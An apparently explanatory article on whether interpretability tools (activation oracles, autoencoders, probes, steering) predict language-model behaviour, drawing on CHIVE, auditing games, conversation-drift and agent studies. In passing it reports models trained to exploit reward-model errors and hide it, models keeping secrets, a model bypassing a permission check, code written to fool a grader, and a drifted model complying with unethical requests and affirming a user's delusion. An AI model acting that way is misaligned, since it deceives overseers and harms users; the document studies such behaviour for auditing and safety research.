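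Karvonen and colleagues tested predictors only on the measured effects of edits, because the investigator's explanations may be incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item was a claim that a particular edit would change the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the cases in between. Renaming the parameters a and b, for example, gives a true claim. The false claims are also plausible, because the investigator had thought those edits worth trying. After the researchers removed claims with vague mechanisms, effects that did not reproduce or edits that changed several things at once, 1,294 claims about Gemma remained.

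A predictor agent read the transcript and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to one of the tools. In each call to the oracle, the predictor could ask one question about a chosen stretch of the transcript. A call to either autoencoder returned descriptions or the 15 most active features at up to 32 token positions. The table gives each predictor's AUC.

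| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and both autoencoders made Gemini considerably worse. The tools also did not help when the model under study was Qwen3-8B, with or without written reasoning, or when the researchers used the full, unfiltered set of 4,433 claims about Gemma. Varying the number of calls and token positions changed Opus's AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, without success. An AUC of 0.81 seems to leave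 room for improvement, but nobody knows how much higher a predictor could score without running the edited prompts.

### Why the tools did not help

The activation-reading tools did affect the predictions, sometimes for the worse. Karvonen and colleagues report that in the random-number case, the natural-language autoencoder described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the predictor attribute the behaviour to the parameter names. In another case, the descriptions misled it. A user asked what goals streamers on the video site Twitch set, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. Changing this default did alter the behaviour. The predictor gave this a 56% chance from the transcript alone, but lowered its estimate to 32% because the autoencoder's descriptions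 mentioned famous streamers and xqc is one.

The main problem, according to Karvonen and colleagues, is that the tools usually identify both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour but not the causal link between them. They had an AI judge search the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for explicit statements of the link, and it found one for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so they contained some information. But most of that information was already in the transcript, and adding the clues to the transcript-based prediction raised its AUC by only 0.001.

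The descriptions also made the predictor more likely to conclude that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. In at least one case, the predictor took the fact that a cause was not mentioned as evidence that it was absent, even though the tool does not reliably report causes.

It is unclear whether better tools would solve this. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the link may be present in the activations but missing from the tools' output, in which case further training could help. Alternatively, activations may not be enough to establish causes, because they record the network's state on one input, while a causal claim is about what would happen on a different input. Recovering the link might then require studying the weights or circuits. Activation patching and steering can test causal links directly, but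 the rules of the test excluded them.

### Finding planted objectives and secrets

The same kinds of tools have done better in auditing games, in which researchers give a model a hidden property and an auditor tries to find it. In 2025, Anthropic had four teams of researchers investigate a model with a hidden objective. Anthropic had trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed errors in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. One supposed error was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these errors and to hide that it was doing so. The three teams with access to the training data found the objective. They could search that data and run behavioural tests as well as use sparse autoencoders, so their success does not show how much the activations contributed.

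Fraser-Taliente and colleagues separated these contributions by giving an AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, different combinations of tools. The auditor could talk to the model, examine its activations and test hypotheses. The researchers trained a natural-language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on general text that did not include the invented documents. To succeed, the auditor's report had to show that the model had learned that its odd habits were documented errors in reward models, rather than just list the habits.

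Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors without access to the training data succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time with the natural-language autoencoder, and less than 3% of the time without it, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found descriptions of the behaviour as a known bias of reward models.

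This is a real improvement, though most audits still failed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any condition, and that the natural-language autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of odd habits discovered. It did raise the success rate of auditors who could search all of the training data, but it gave no benefit when they could search only the documents from the first stage of training, because a search for "reward model" found the invented research almost immediately.

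The choice of layer also mattered. The output of an autoencoder trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network referred to individual habits but not reward models. The researchers used a layer just before the midpoint, where earlier work on the same model had located a feature for reward-model bias. An auditor who did not know the model's objective would not have that guidance.

Activation oracles have passed similar tests. In the 2025 oracle study, Karvonen and colleagues used an oracle on 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best previous interpretability method. It also outperformed previous internal methods on two other secret-keeping tasks. But it matched or outperformed the best method that used only inputs and outputs on just two of the three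 tasks. That method had the model complete a user's message that began with words like "The secret is".

### What differs between audits and CHIVE

In an audit, the important information is missing from the transcript. Nothing in a recipe relates to reward models, so a description that mentions them stands out. In CHIVE, the cause is usually visible in the prompt. The prompt shows that the parameters are called max and min, for example, but it is hard to tell whether those names matter more than the surrounding script or the wording of the request. Karvonen and colleagues give this as the main reason the results differ. They add that training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave unusually clear traces in its activations, which would make planted secrets easier to find than natural ones.

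The auditor can also follow up a lead by questioning the model, whereas CHIVE's predictor has to decide how much to trust the tool without running anything. If checking takes little effort, a tool that gives many bad leads and an occasional good one may still be useful. However, auditors may not need the tool to get those leads. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had pointed to the cause of a behaviour, and asked two older Claude models to guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. In every case, the reported cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. The planted objective seems harder to guess, since auditors without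 the autoencoder almost never identified it.

Anthropic uses these tools in safety audits before releasing models, for example to look for unspoken suspicion that a scenario is a test. Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why their result may not apply there:

- Most behaviours in CHIVE are simple mistakes or odd choices. A model that writes code to fool a grader may represent what it is doing more distinctly.
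- Audits often ask what a model believed, which is a different question from how an edit would change its behaviour.
- Auditors can concentrate on unusually specific or surprising outputs, which may be more informative than the average output in CHIVE.

Karvonen and colleagues do not think these differences justify much confidence. Claims about a model's beliefs often imply something about how it would behave in other circumstances. Suppose an audit finds that a model bypassed a permission check because it considered the bypass legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check when it considered doing so illegitimate, and CHIVE tests such claims. They conclude that causal claims based on these tools should count only as suggestive evidence. They also note that most published audit cases lack a comparison with somebody who has read only the transcript, so it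 is usually impossible to tell how much the tools added.

### Checking that an explanation is not empty

Activation oracles are trained partly to recover nearby words, so they can answer many questions by reconstructing the transcript. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, designed a test in which this would not help. They gave Qwen3-32B mathematical problems, some of which lacked necessary information, and collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in its reasoning on both kinds of problem. The model's internal state should have differed between the two kinds even where the words were the same. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases and never identified what was missing.

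In another test, researchers steered the model very slightly towards talking like a pirate. A language model that read the output detected nothing unusual, but the oracle detected a change. The activations contained information that the transcript did not, but researchers had put it there, as they had with the planted objectives.

Better training has only partly solved these problems. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) produced oracles that were less vague and invented fewer details, but they describe the gains in capability as marginal. They also found that some earlier tests had understated the oracles' ability. On one test of whether a model was deferring to a user's opinion, the original oracle's yes-or-no answers were right only half the time, yet its AUC was 0.83, because it leaned towards "no" on every question but less strongly when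 the correct answer was "yes". Even so, the researchers say that reading a model's written reasoning often gives the same insight as the oracle.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders on a more practical task, detecting harmful intent in prompts. Linear probes on the raw activations outperformed probes on the autoencoder's features, including on kinds of prompts that were not in the training data. The team then made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. The raw activations were useful for this task, so the problem lay in converting them into features. Linear probes can also run on live traffic, which a later section covers.

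*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) raises a more general doubt. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis that was standard at the time found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper collects similar results from AI, in which probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have no learned mechanism to explain. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports the same problem for automated ratings of features.

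In a small demonstration in *The Dead Salmons*, a probe on a randomly initialised language model classified film reviews as positive or negative with better than trivial accuracy. Even a random network passes on information about which words it received, so the probe's accuracy does not show that the network computes sentiment. One remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on randomised copies of the network. If the real network gives a stronger result than each of 20 such copies, the p-value is 1/21, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

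Several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. The paper describes this as the deeper problem, and a comparison with random networks does not solve it. The explanations may give the same predictions for every input in the study but different ones for new inputs, like the counting and nesting rules in the previous section. For anyone who wants to predict behaviour, this matters more than the occasional false discovery.

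CHIVE and the auditing games partly protect against plausible but empty explanations, because they score tools against facts that researchers can check. Such an explanation should not help a predictor or reveal a planted objective. The dead salmon critique applies most to claims about what a released model believed or intended, which researchers usually cannot check in this way.

### Training models to predict their own behaviour

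CHIVE's experiment records can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to predict how edits to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. Each model received one of its own transcripts and a claim about an edit, and answered yes or no. The training sets contained about 37,000 and 40,000 claims.

Both models improved substantially on behaviours that were not in the training data, and came within 0.03 AUC of Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. On the unfiltered claims, they outperformed it by 0.015 and 0.033. They also improved on transcripts from simulated safety tests, although the training data came from ordinary conversations and tool-use examples.

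The training also helped with a task it had not included. Users described a personal dispute, gave their own opinion on whether the writer was in the wrong, and asked for a verdict. The researchers asked the model whether its verdict would change if the user's opinion were removed. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes every time. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82% of cases where the opinion had changed the verdict and 9% of cases where it had made little or no difference. Qwen3.5-397B never answered yes before training, and afterwards did so in only 11% of cases where the opinion had changed the verdict.

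Yes-or-no predictions are of limited use if nobody has thought of the right edit to ask about, so Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models to give open-ended explanations of their behaviour. These explanations helped weaker predictors, but they were often wrong despite being specific and confident, which made stronger predictors less accurate.

If a model has privileged access to its own internal state, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model can. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on about 24,000 claims about themselves and the same number about each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Karvonen and colleagues allow that an advantage for self-prediction might appear with more training data, and earlier research found one for the same two models on a narrower task. In this experiment,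 however, the models seem to have learned general patterns in the studied model's behaviour, which an outsider can learn equally well from records of past runs.

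## Language models over long interactions

The tests in the previous section mostly concerned a single response. In use, a chatbot or agent may work through dozens of turns, and every earlier message can affect how it processes the next one. A direction in a model's activations that separates true answers from false ones on short prompts may therefore be unreliable for checking its answers on turn 20. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, and found conversations after which true answers lay on the "false" side of such a direction.

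### Fitting a direction for true answers

Lampinen and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma-3-27B, one of the models in the CHIVE experiment. They had a language model write yes-or-no questions and then rewrite each one to reverse the correct answer, so that "yes" and "no" were correct equally often. Some questions were generic, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and should have the same answer in any conversation. Others related to the topic of a particular conversation. One of these was "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective conscious experiences), and the researchers treated "no" as its factual answer.

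They gave Gemma each generic question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", regardless of what Gemma would have answered, and recorded its activations at the answer. They then trained a linear probe on 90% of the questions to tell true answers from false ones, and kept the other 10% for testing. The probe gives each answer a score φ(q, a), which is positive on the "true" side and negative on the "false" side. To summarise a set of questions, the researchers add up the gaps between the score of the true answer, a⁺, and the score of the false answer, a⁻:

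margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Suppose a set contains two questions. Before a conversation, the true answers score 2 and 1 and the false answers −1 and −2, so the margin is 3 + 3 = 6. Afterwards, the true answers score −2 and 1 and the false answers 2 and 0, so the margin is −4 + 1 = −3. A negative margin means that the probe scores the false answers higher than the true ones overall, though it may still score the true answer higher on some questions.

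The first test was a three-turn prompt. The user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two worked examples follow, and in one of them the model agrees that the Earth is larger than the sun. Before the prompt, the probe cleanly separated true answers from false ones. The separation weakened after the announcement and reversed after the examples. A direction that separated ethical from unethical answers also reversed, and both reversals occurred in Qwen3-14B as well.

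This may only mean that the probe had never detected truth. Chatbots normally learn to answer truthfully, so a probe trained on ordinary prompts could detect which answer the model is supposed to give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the probe on a mixture of ordinary and opposite-day prompts. To do well on both, the probe had to identify true answers even when the model was supposed to give false ones.

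### Conversations that reverse the direction

The researchers then applied the refitted probe throughout two longer conversations. One was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model explained the spiritual power of chakras, the energy centres of some Indian traditions, and eventually described itself as a god. In both, the margin stayed roughly the same for generic questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic.

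Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way. The table gives the percentage of questions it answered correctly in each context.

| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
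| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

This makes behaviour harder to predict than a simple reversal would. On opposite day, the refitted probe is supposed to put true answers on the "true" side while Gemma gives false ones. After the chakras conversation, the probe and Gemma's answers were both reversed. The probe's score matches the facts on opposite day but Gemma's answers after the chakras conversation, so someone who saw only the score would not know which it matched.

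Lampinen and colleagues think the best explanation is role play, meaning that the activations reflect the part the model is playing at that moment rather than a lasting change in what it knows. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth with each change of speaker. Science fiction had much less effect. After Gemma had supposedly written a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin for questions about the story barely moved, presumably because a model can tell a story without claiming that it is true.

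A single exchange could also undo part of the change. The researchers added a turn to the chakras conversation in which the user tells the model that it is being evaluated, and the model criticises its earlier responses. The margin for chakra questions moved most of the way back but remained below zero. Unexpectedly, the margin for generic questions also shrank. Gemma still answered about 95% of those correctly, so an internal measurement can change noticeably while the behaviour it is meant to track stays the same.

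Larger models were more susceptible. The 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 showed somewhat weaker reversals than the 27-billion one, and the 4-billion version showed little change. The researchers tested only a few conversations, because each one needed its own set of questions, and they chose dramatic ones, so it is hard to know how common such reversals are in ordinary use. They also can't rule out that asking the question changes the role the model is playing.

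Steering had inconsistent effects too. For this test, Lampinen and colleagues used activations from just before the answer to find a direction that made Gemma more likely to say "yes". Steering along it worked as intended with no preceding conversation and after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakras conversation it made Gemma more likely to say "no". A developer who had tested the intervention only on the long consciousness conversation would have wrongly concluded that it was safe to use on others.

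### Text the model did not write

The first of these conversations came from published research on another model, and a language model wrote the second as a script. Lampinen and colleagues renamed the speaker Gemma and replayed both conversations as though Gemma had written them. They then repeated the consciousness conversation with Gemma writing its own replies, changing the user's messages only where those replies required it. The topic questions reversed in much the same way.

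The probe also came from text that Gemma did not write, since the researchers supplied every "Yes" and "No". It still worked on new generic questions, even after long conversations. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) give another example in *The Assistant Axis*. They fed a chat model's responses into its base model, the version before any chatbot training, and found nearly the same main directions of variation between characters as in the chat model.

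These results fit those of Oldfield and colleagues, whose monitors lost little accuracy when applied to a replay instead of the original run. Researchers can therefore study a model's activations in a rare conversation by using a script, without waiting for the model to produce that conversation. However, a replay is an open-loop test, so it shows what activations the model would have at a given point in a conversation, but not how likely the model and a real user are to reach that point.

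### Measuring drift from the assistant role

If a model's activations depend on the role it is playing, it would help to measure the role directly. Lu and colleagues did this for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They instructed each model to play 275 characters, including a consultant, a ghost and a jester, and collected 1,200 responses per character to questions that different characters should answer differently. For each character that a model played convincingly, they averaged the activations over its responses. They also averaged the activations from responses in the model's normal role as an AI assistant. The assistant axis is the difference:

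v = (average as the assistant) − (average over the characters)

A model's position on the axis is the component of its activations along v. The axis is close to the direction along which the characters differ most, with evaluators and consultants at the assistant end and bards and ghosts at the other. Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to claim to be someone else. When told to act as an economist, Qwen normally still introduced itself as a language model, but under steering it described being born in São Paulo.

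To measure drift, Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. During coding and writing help, the models stayed near the assistant end. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they moved steadily away from it. This happened in all three models tested, regardless of which of three other models played the user. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept a model in its usual role, while emotional disclosures and demands that it reflect on its own nature moved it away from that role.

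Most of the drift seems to come from the user's messages rather than from something that builds up inside the model. Lu and colleagues converted each user message into an embedding, a vector that summarises its meaning. The latest message alone explained 53 to 77% of the variance in the model's next position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous response. They conclude that the position depends more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before. In one conversation, Qwen had accepted the role of an insider-trading broker and complied with unethical requests. A series of ordinary requests for explanations then brought it back to the normal range. When the user next asked how to obtain a fake passport, it refused in half of the repeated runs.

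This makes a model's current position easy to measure but its future position hard to forecast. Where the model will be in ten turns depends on what the user writes, and the user is responding to the model. In another conversation, a simulated user came to believe they were uncovering a theory of AI consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality", and the user's later messages went further in the same direction.

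Position on the axis partly predicts harmful answers. Lu and colleagues created 2,750 different opening turns by combining characters with harmless questions, then followed each with 440 harmful requests. The further a model was from the assistant end after the first turn, the more often it complied with the harmful request. The correlations had magnitudes between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounts for roughly 15 to 27% of the variance in compliance. Responses near the assistant end were very rarely harmful. Further away, the rate of harmful answers depends heavily on the character. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. The axis does not distinguish these two characters, although a person reading the transcript would immediately see which one the model was playing.

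The researchers also used the axis to limit drift. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum τ for the position and changes the activations h only when they fall below it. With v scaled to length one, the rule is

h(new) = h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the position. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the rule adds 2v, which brings the position up to 5. If the position is 6, nothing changes. Applied to several layers of Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful responses to prompts that assign a harmful character by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

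Capping also improved the responses in conversations with vulnerable users. Qwen no longer endorsed the user's theory of AI consciousness, and Llama recognised signs of serious distress that it had missed without capping. But Lu and colleagues tested this by replaying the user's original messages, and a real user might have replied differently to a more careful answer. The replays therefore show that individual responses improved, but not how the conversations would have gone. The users were also simulated, and the three models were not among the most advanced available.

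### End states of self-conversation

If a second copy of the model takes the user's place, the same weights determine both sides of the conversation, apart from the opening message and the randomness in sampling tokens. A long interaction of this kind should be easier to predict from the model's internals than one with a human user, because a researcher who has the network also has nearly all of its environment.

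Long conversations between language models often settle into recognisable end states. In the best-known example, Anthropic had two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other in 2025. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that more than 90% of these conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with hardly any words. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, after the term for a state that a dynamical system tends to approach from many starting points. One proposed explanation is that each copy replies in a slightly more positive tone than the other, and the small increases add up.

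Other models reach different end states. A 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, describes 30-turn self-conversations that began with five differently worded invitations to talk about anything. Each model reached roughly the same end state from all five. In one conversation about rock climbing, both copies ended up repeating "Grades are local" and "Different gym, different scale." One of the post's authors guesses in the comments that the loop takes the model so far from its training data that its chatbot habits weaken and it behaves more like a base model. If so, the model's own outputs would be causing a distribution shift.

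Ko and Geiping studied end states more systematically. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns and compared embeddings of the final responses. When both debaters were the same model, each model's final embeddings tended to fall in their own region. The statistic they use to show this is weak. It is the average squared distance between a model's final embeddings and those of its nearest neighbour, divided by the spread of the model's own embeddings. They interpret any value above 1 as separation. But the average distance between two groups of points already includes the spread within each group, so the statistic cannot fall below 1, and two models with identically distributed embeddings would each score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2.

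The repeated runs are better evidence. Selected models returned to similar regions with three different random seeds, and the models stayed separated when both copies had a neutral role instead of arguing for or against. Claude Haiku 4.5, which commented on the conversation itself far more than the other debaters did, behaved similarly in a different kind of experiment. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, part of an unofficial online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that when Anthropic let Haiku 4.5 talk freely to itself, "meta-conversation" was its most common topic, at about 50% of conversations.

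Where a model ends up depends partly on its partner. When Ko and Geiping paired different models, each usually finished somewhere between its own end state and its partner's. On a scale from 0 (the model's own end state) to 1 (its partner's), Claude Haiku moved 0.27 on average and GPT-4.1 nano moved 0.67. The models also moved between 0.73 and 0.89 on the same scale in directions unrelated to the partner's end state, though some of this may be ordinary variation between runs. Knowing how two models behave alone therefore helps predict which will influence the other more, but leaves much of the outcome unpredicted.

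End states also differ between versions of a model. In the summary of Anthropic's tests, the most common topic was consciousness for Claude Opus 4, "performativity" for Opus 4.6 and uncertainty for Mythos Preview. According to Section 7 of the same summary, 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in coherent loops of discussion about the conversation itself, rather than in bliss or strings of emoji.

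These researchers all found the end states by running the models and reading or embedding the text, and none derived an end state from weights or activations. Self-conversation is evidence that long interactions can be regular enough to predict, but so far the successful predictions have come from records of earlier conversations.

### A web agent that invents page elements

Language models also have long interactions as web agents, which receive pages that neither they nor a user wrote. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, applied most of the standard tools for internal analysis to one common error of these agents, trying to use a button or search box that does not exist.

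The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, working on live websites for up to ten actions per task. At each step, its prompt contained the task, a simplified version of the page, up to three of its previous steps and a list of every available action. It was instructed to write a one-sentence thought and then copy an action from the list. Aghzal and colleagues collected 300 episodes with 2,071 actions, 32.6% of which were not on the list. In one episode, the agent was asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the site of the car dealer CarMax. It tried to type into a search box that was not there, when it could have clicked a link labelled "Shop".

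The researchers looked at which words the activations in each layer would produce if the network stopped at that layer. During these errors, they found generic labels such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore" in the later layers. The agent seems to settle on something websites usually have and then write it down without checking whether this one does.

Probes were trained to distinguish invented actions from valid ones, with all the actions from any one episode kept in the same data split. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the best probe had an AUC of 0.80. Probes did better at the point where the model begins to name the page element. Software can already catch all of these errors after the action is written by looking it up in the list of valid actions. The probe is therefore useful only if the earlier warning is useful, or if the direction it found can be used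 to prevent the error.

Aghzal and colleagues prevented many errors by steering the model towards the "valid" side of the direction at the point where it begins to name the element. They then repeated the test with the actions in a numbered list instead of JSON, a structured data format, but still used the direction they had found with JSON. The table gives the percentage of invented actions that became valid and the percentage of valid actions that became invented.

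| Steering strength | JSON: fixed | JSON: broken | Numbered list: fixed | Numbered list: broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9 | 0.0 | 19.4 | 0.0 |
| 20 | 75.6 | 3.1 | 41.9 | 2.3 |
| 40 | 85.4 | 7.0 | 58.1 | 7.0 |
| 60 | 48.8 | 30.2 | – | – |
| 80 | 0.0 | 96.9 | – | – |

At the best strength, steering fixed 85% of errors and made 7% of valid actions invalid. If these rates held for all 2,071 actions, the share of invented actions would fall from 32.6% to about 9.5%, and half of the remaining errors would be new ones caused by steering. The sample seems to have been small, since every fix rate for the JSON format is a multiple of 1/41, so 85% would be 35 of 41 errors. An action also counts as "fixed" if it exists on the page, even if it is the wrong thing to click, and the figures do not measure whether the agent would complete more tasks.

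The new list format gave the agent the same choices, but steering fixed only 58% of errors, down from 85%, and the probe became much less accurate. The direction must therefore partly reflect how the prompt presents the actions. For a shopping agent, a shop's redesign or a developer's small edit to the prompt could have a similar effect.

### Three assumptions that failed

Aghzal and colleagues explain their mixed results by three assumptions that standard methods make and that this agent violated.

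Circuit analysis assumes that a few components and a few parts of the input account for a behaviour. The researchers tried amplifying the MLPs in one layer at a time and adding noise to individual attention heads. Some of these changes made valid actions invalid, but the results were often garbled strings, unlike the sensible-looking search boxes that the agent invents by itself. This suggests that the changes damaged the network without reproducing the cause of its natural errors. They then tried dozens of combinations of components. The best one tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved the output of the MLPs in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of errors and broke 2.4% of valid actions. Also amplifying the heads in layer 27 lowered the share of errors fixed to 5.9% and raised the share of valid actions broken to 27.6%.

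The relevant part of the input also varied. For errors where the agent wrote "Search", activation patching identified the list of actions as the main influence. This is little help, because the list is long and patching does not show which of its properties led the agent to invent a search box. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element before, so it could still copy the name from its record of previous steps when the researchers corrupted the list. An explanation based on the list would therefore be correct for only some of the clicks that look identical from the outside.

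Activation patching also assumes that the input distribution stays the same. It needs two runs that differ in one respect, such as the runs with the $190 and $140 chairs in the first section. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create such pairs by deleting the action the agent had chosen and running the agent again. Only 38% of these deletions led the agent to invent an action. By the next step, the agent chose the same action in only 28% of pairs, and the pages it was on shared about half of their words. Activations from one run could no longer substitute for those from the other, because they came from different situations.

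Sparse autoencoders depend on a stable distribution in another way, because they learn features from their training text. Aghzal and colleagues applied an existing autoencoder with 131,072 features to the agent. The features that differed most between valid and invented actions mostly promoted words unrelated to the error. The researchers suspect that ordinary text contains too few examples of an agent pursuing a goal through a website for an autoencoder to learn the relevant concepts.

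Finally, many methods assume that a model makes a decision at one moment, so that a researcher can study the token where the error appears. The AUC of 0.80 at the end of the prompt counts against this, because information about the error is present before the agent has written its thought. Aghzal and colleagues interpret this as an early commitment to an invented action. A simpler possible explanation is that some pages make the error more likely, for instance because they lack the search box that the task seems to call for, and the probe may detect this before the model has committed to anything. The steering results are consistent with both explanations. At the end of the prompt, steering fixed at most 41.5% of errors and broke 10.8% of valid actions. It became twice as effective only after the agent had written its thought and was about to name the element.

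## Game-playing agents and robots whose plans can be decoded

Activation patching failed on the web agent partly because one different click led to different pages. In a puzzle game, researchers control every square and know what each move will do. They can read an intended route from an agent's activations, let the agent continue playing and see whether it follows the route. Such experiments on Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a grid, give the strongest evidence so far that internal analysis can predict behaviour in a closed loop.

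### Reading a route from activations

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays on an 8×8 board with walls, four boxes and four targets. The agent has to get every box onto a target. It can push boxes but not pull them, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. Nothing in the game is hidden or random.

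The agent is a recurrent network with three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, the network runs through its layers three times, and each pass is called a tick. Bush and colleagues trained it by rewarding progress, without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure. The trained agent solved 97.3% of new levels.

To find out whether the network represents a plan, the researchers gave every square two labels: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, and the direction in which the agent will next step onto it. Either label can be "never". The labels depend on what the agent does during the rest of the level, so a probe that predicts them from current activations predicts part of a closed-loop trajectory.

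Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on 3,000 levels and tested them on another 1,000. Most squares have the label "never", which would make plain accuracy misleading, so they used the F1 score. With P as the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct and R as the share of real cases it finds,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table gives the range of F1 scores across the four directions. The activations come from the middle layer, and the comparison probes receive the contents of the same squares on the board.

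| Prediction | Squares the probe reads | From activations | From the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next push of a box | 1 | 0.91–0.93 | 0–0.31 |
| Next push of a box | 3×3 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.40–0.42 |
| Agent's next step onto the square | 1 | 0.82–0.83 | 0–0.23 |
| Agent's next step onto the square | 3×3 | 0.86–0.87 | 0.33–0.35 |

The single-square probe has only 160 weights, too few to work out a route by itself, so the network must have computed most of the route. But the comparison probes are a weak baseline, because they are also linear and receive only a small part of the board as input. A good human player, or a second network trained to imitate the agent, could probably predict many of the pushes from the full board. The scores therefore show that the plan is in the activations, but not how much better the activations predict the pushes than a capable observer would.

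When there are several boxes to move, the decoded plan shows where each will go but usually not which one the agent will push first. Probes trained on a whole layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead did only slightly better than probes trained on the board itself.

### How the plan forms

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) showed that the probes were not strictly necessary. They studied a separately trained network of the same design. They call each of the 32 numbers, tracked across all squares, a channel, so the three layers have 96 channels. They inspected the channels one at a time and found 59 that carry parts of the plan. For example, a "box-right" channel is active on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right.

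The weights that connect these channels show how a route grows:

1. The boxes and targets on the board activate the channels at nearby squares.
2. One set of weights extends a route forwards from a box, one square at a time, and another extends it backwards from a target. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a route tends to turn only when it has to.
3. Walls produce negative activations. These spread back along a blocked route and erase it, which lets an alternative develop.
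4. If two routes leave a box in different directions, their channels suppress each other until the stronger one wins.

Bush and colleagues saw the same kind of growth with their probes. When they forced the agent to stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the decoded plans became steadily more accurate.

The researchers also built levels with one box and target at the entrance to a corridor and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearest target permanently blocks the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but it needed three extra steps to do so when the corridor was 14 squares long. In the long-corridor examples that the researchers show, the early plan includes the push that blocks the corridor, and the agent fails all of these levels if it has to move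 immediately. If the agent has more time, the plan extends back from the far end until it reaches the entrance and changes. A person who read the early plan could have predicted the mistake.

### From decoded plan to action on a small board

A simplified board, based on a diagram by Taufeeque and colleagues, has one box and no inner walls. The agent starts directly above the box. Arrows mark the squares where a box-down or box-right channel is active.

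| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | | agent | | |
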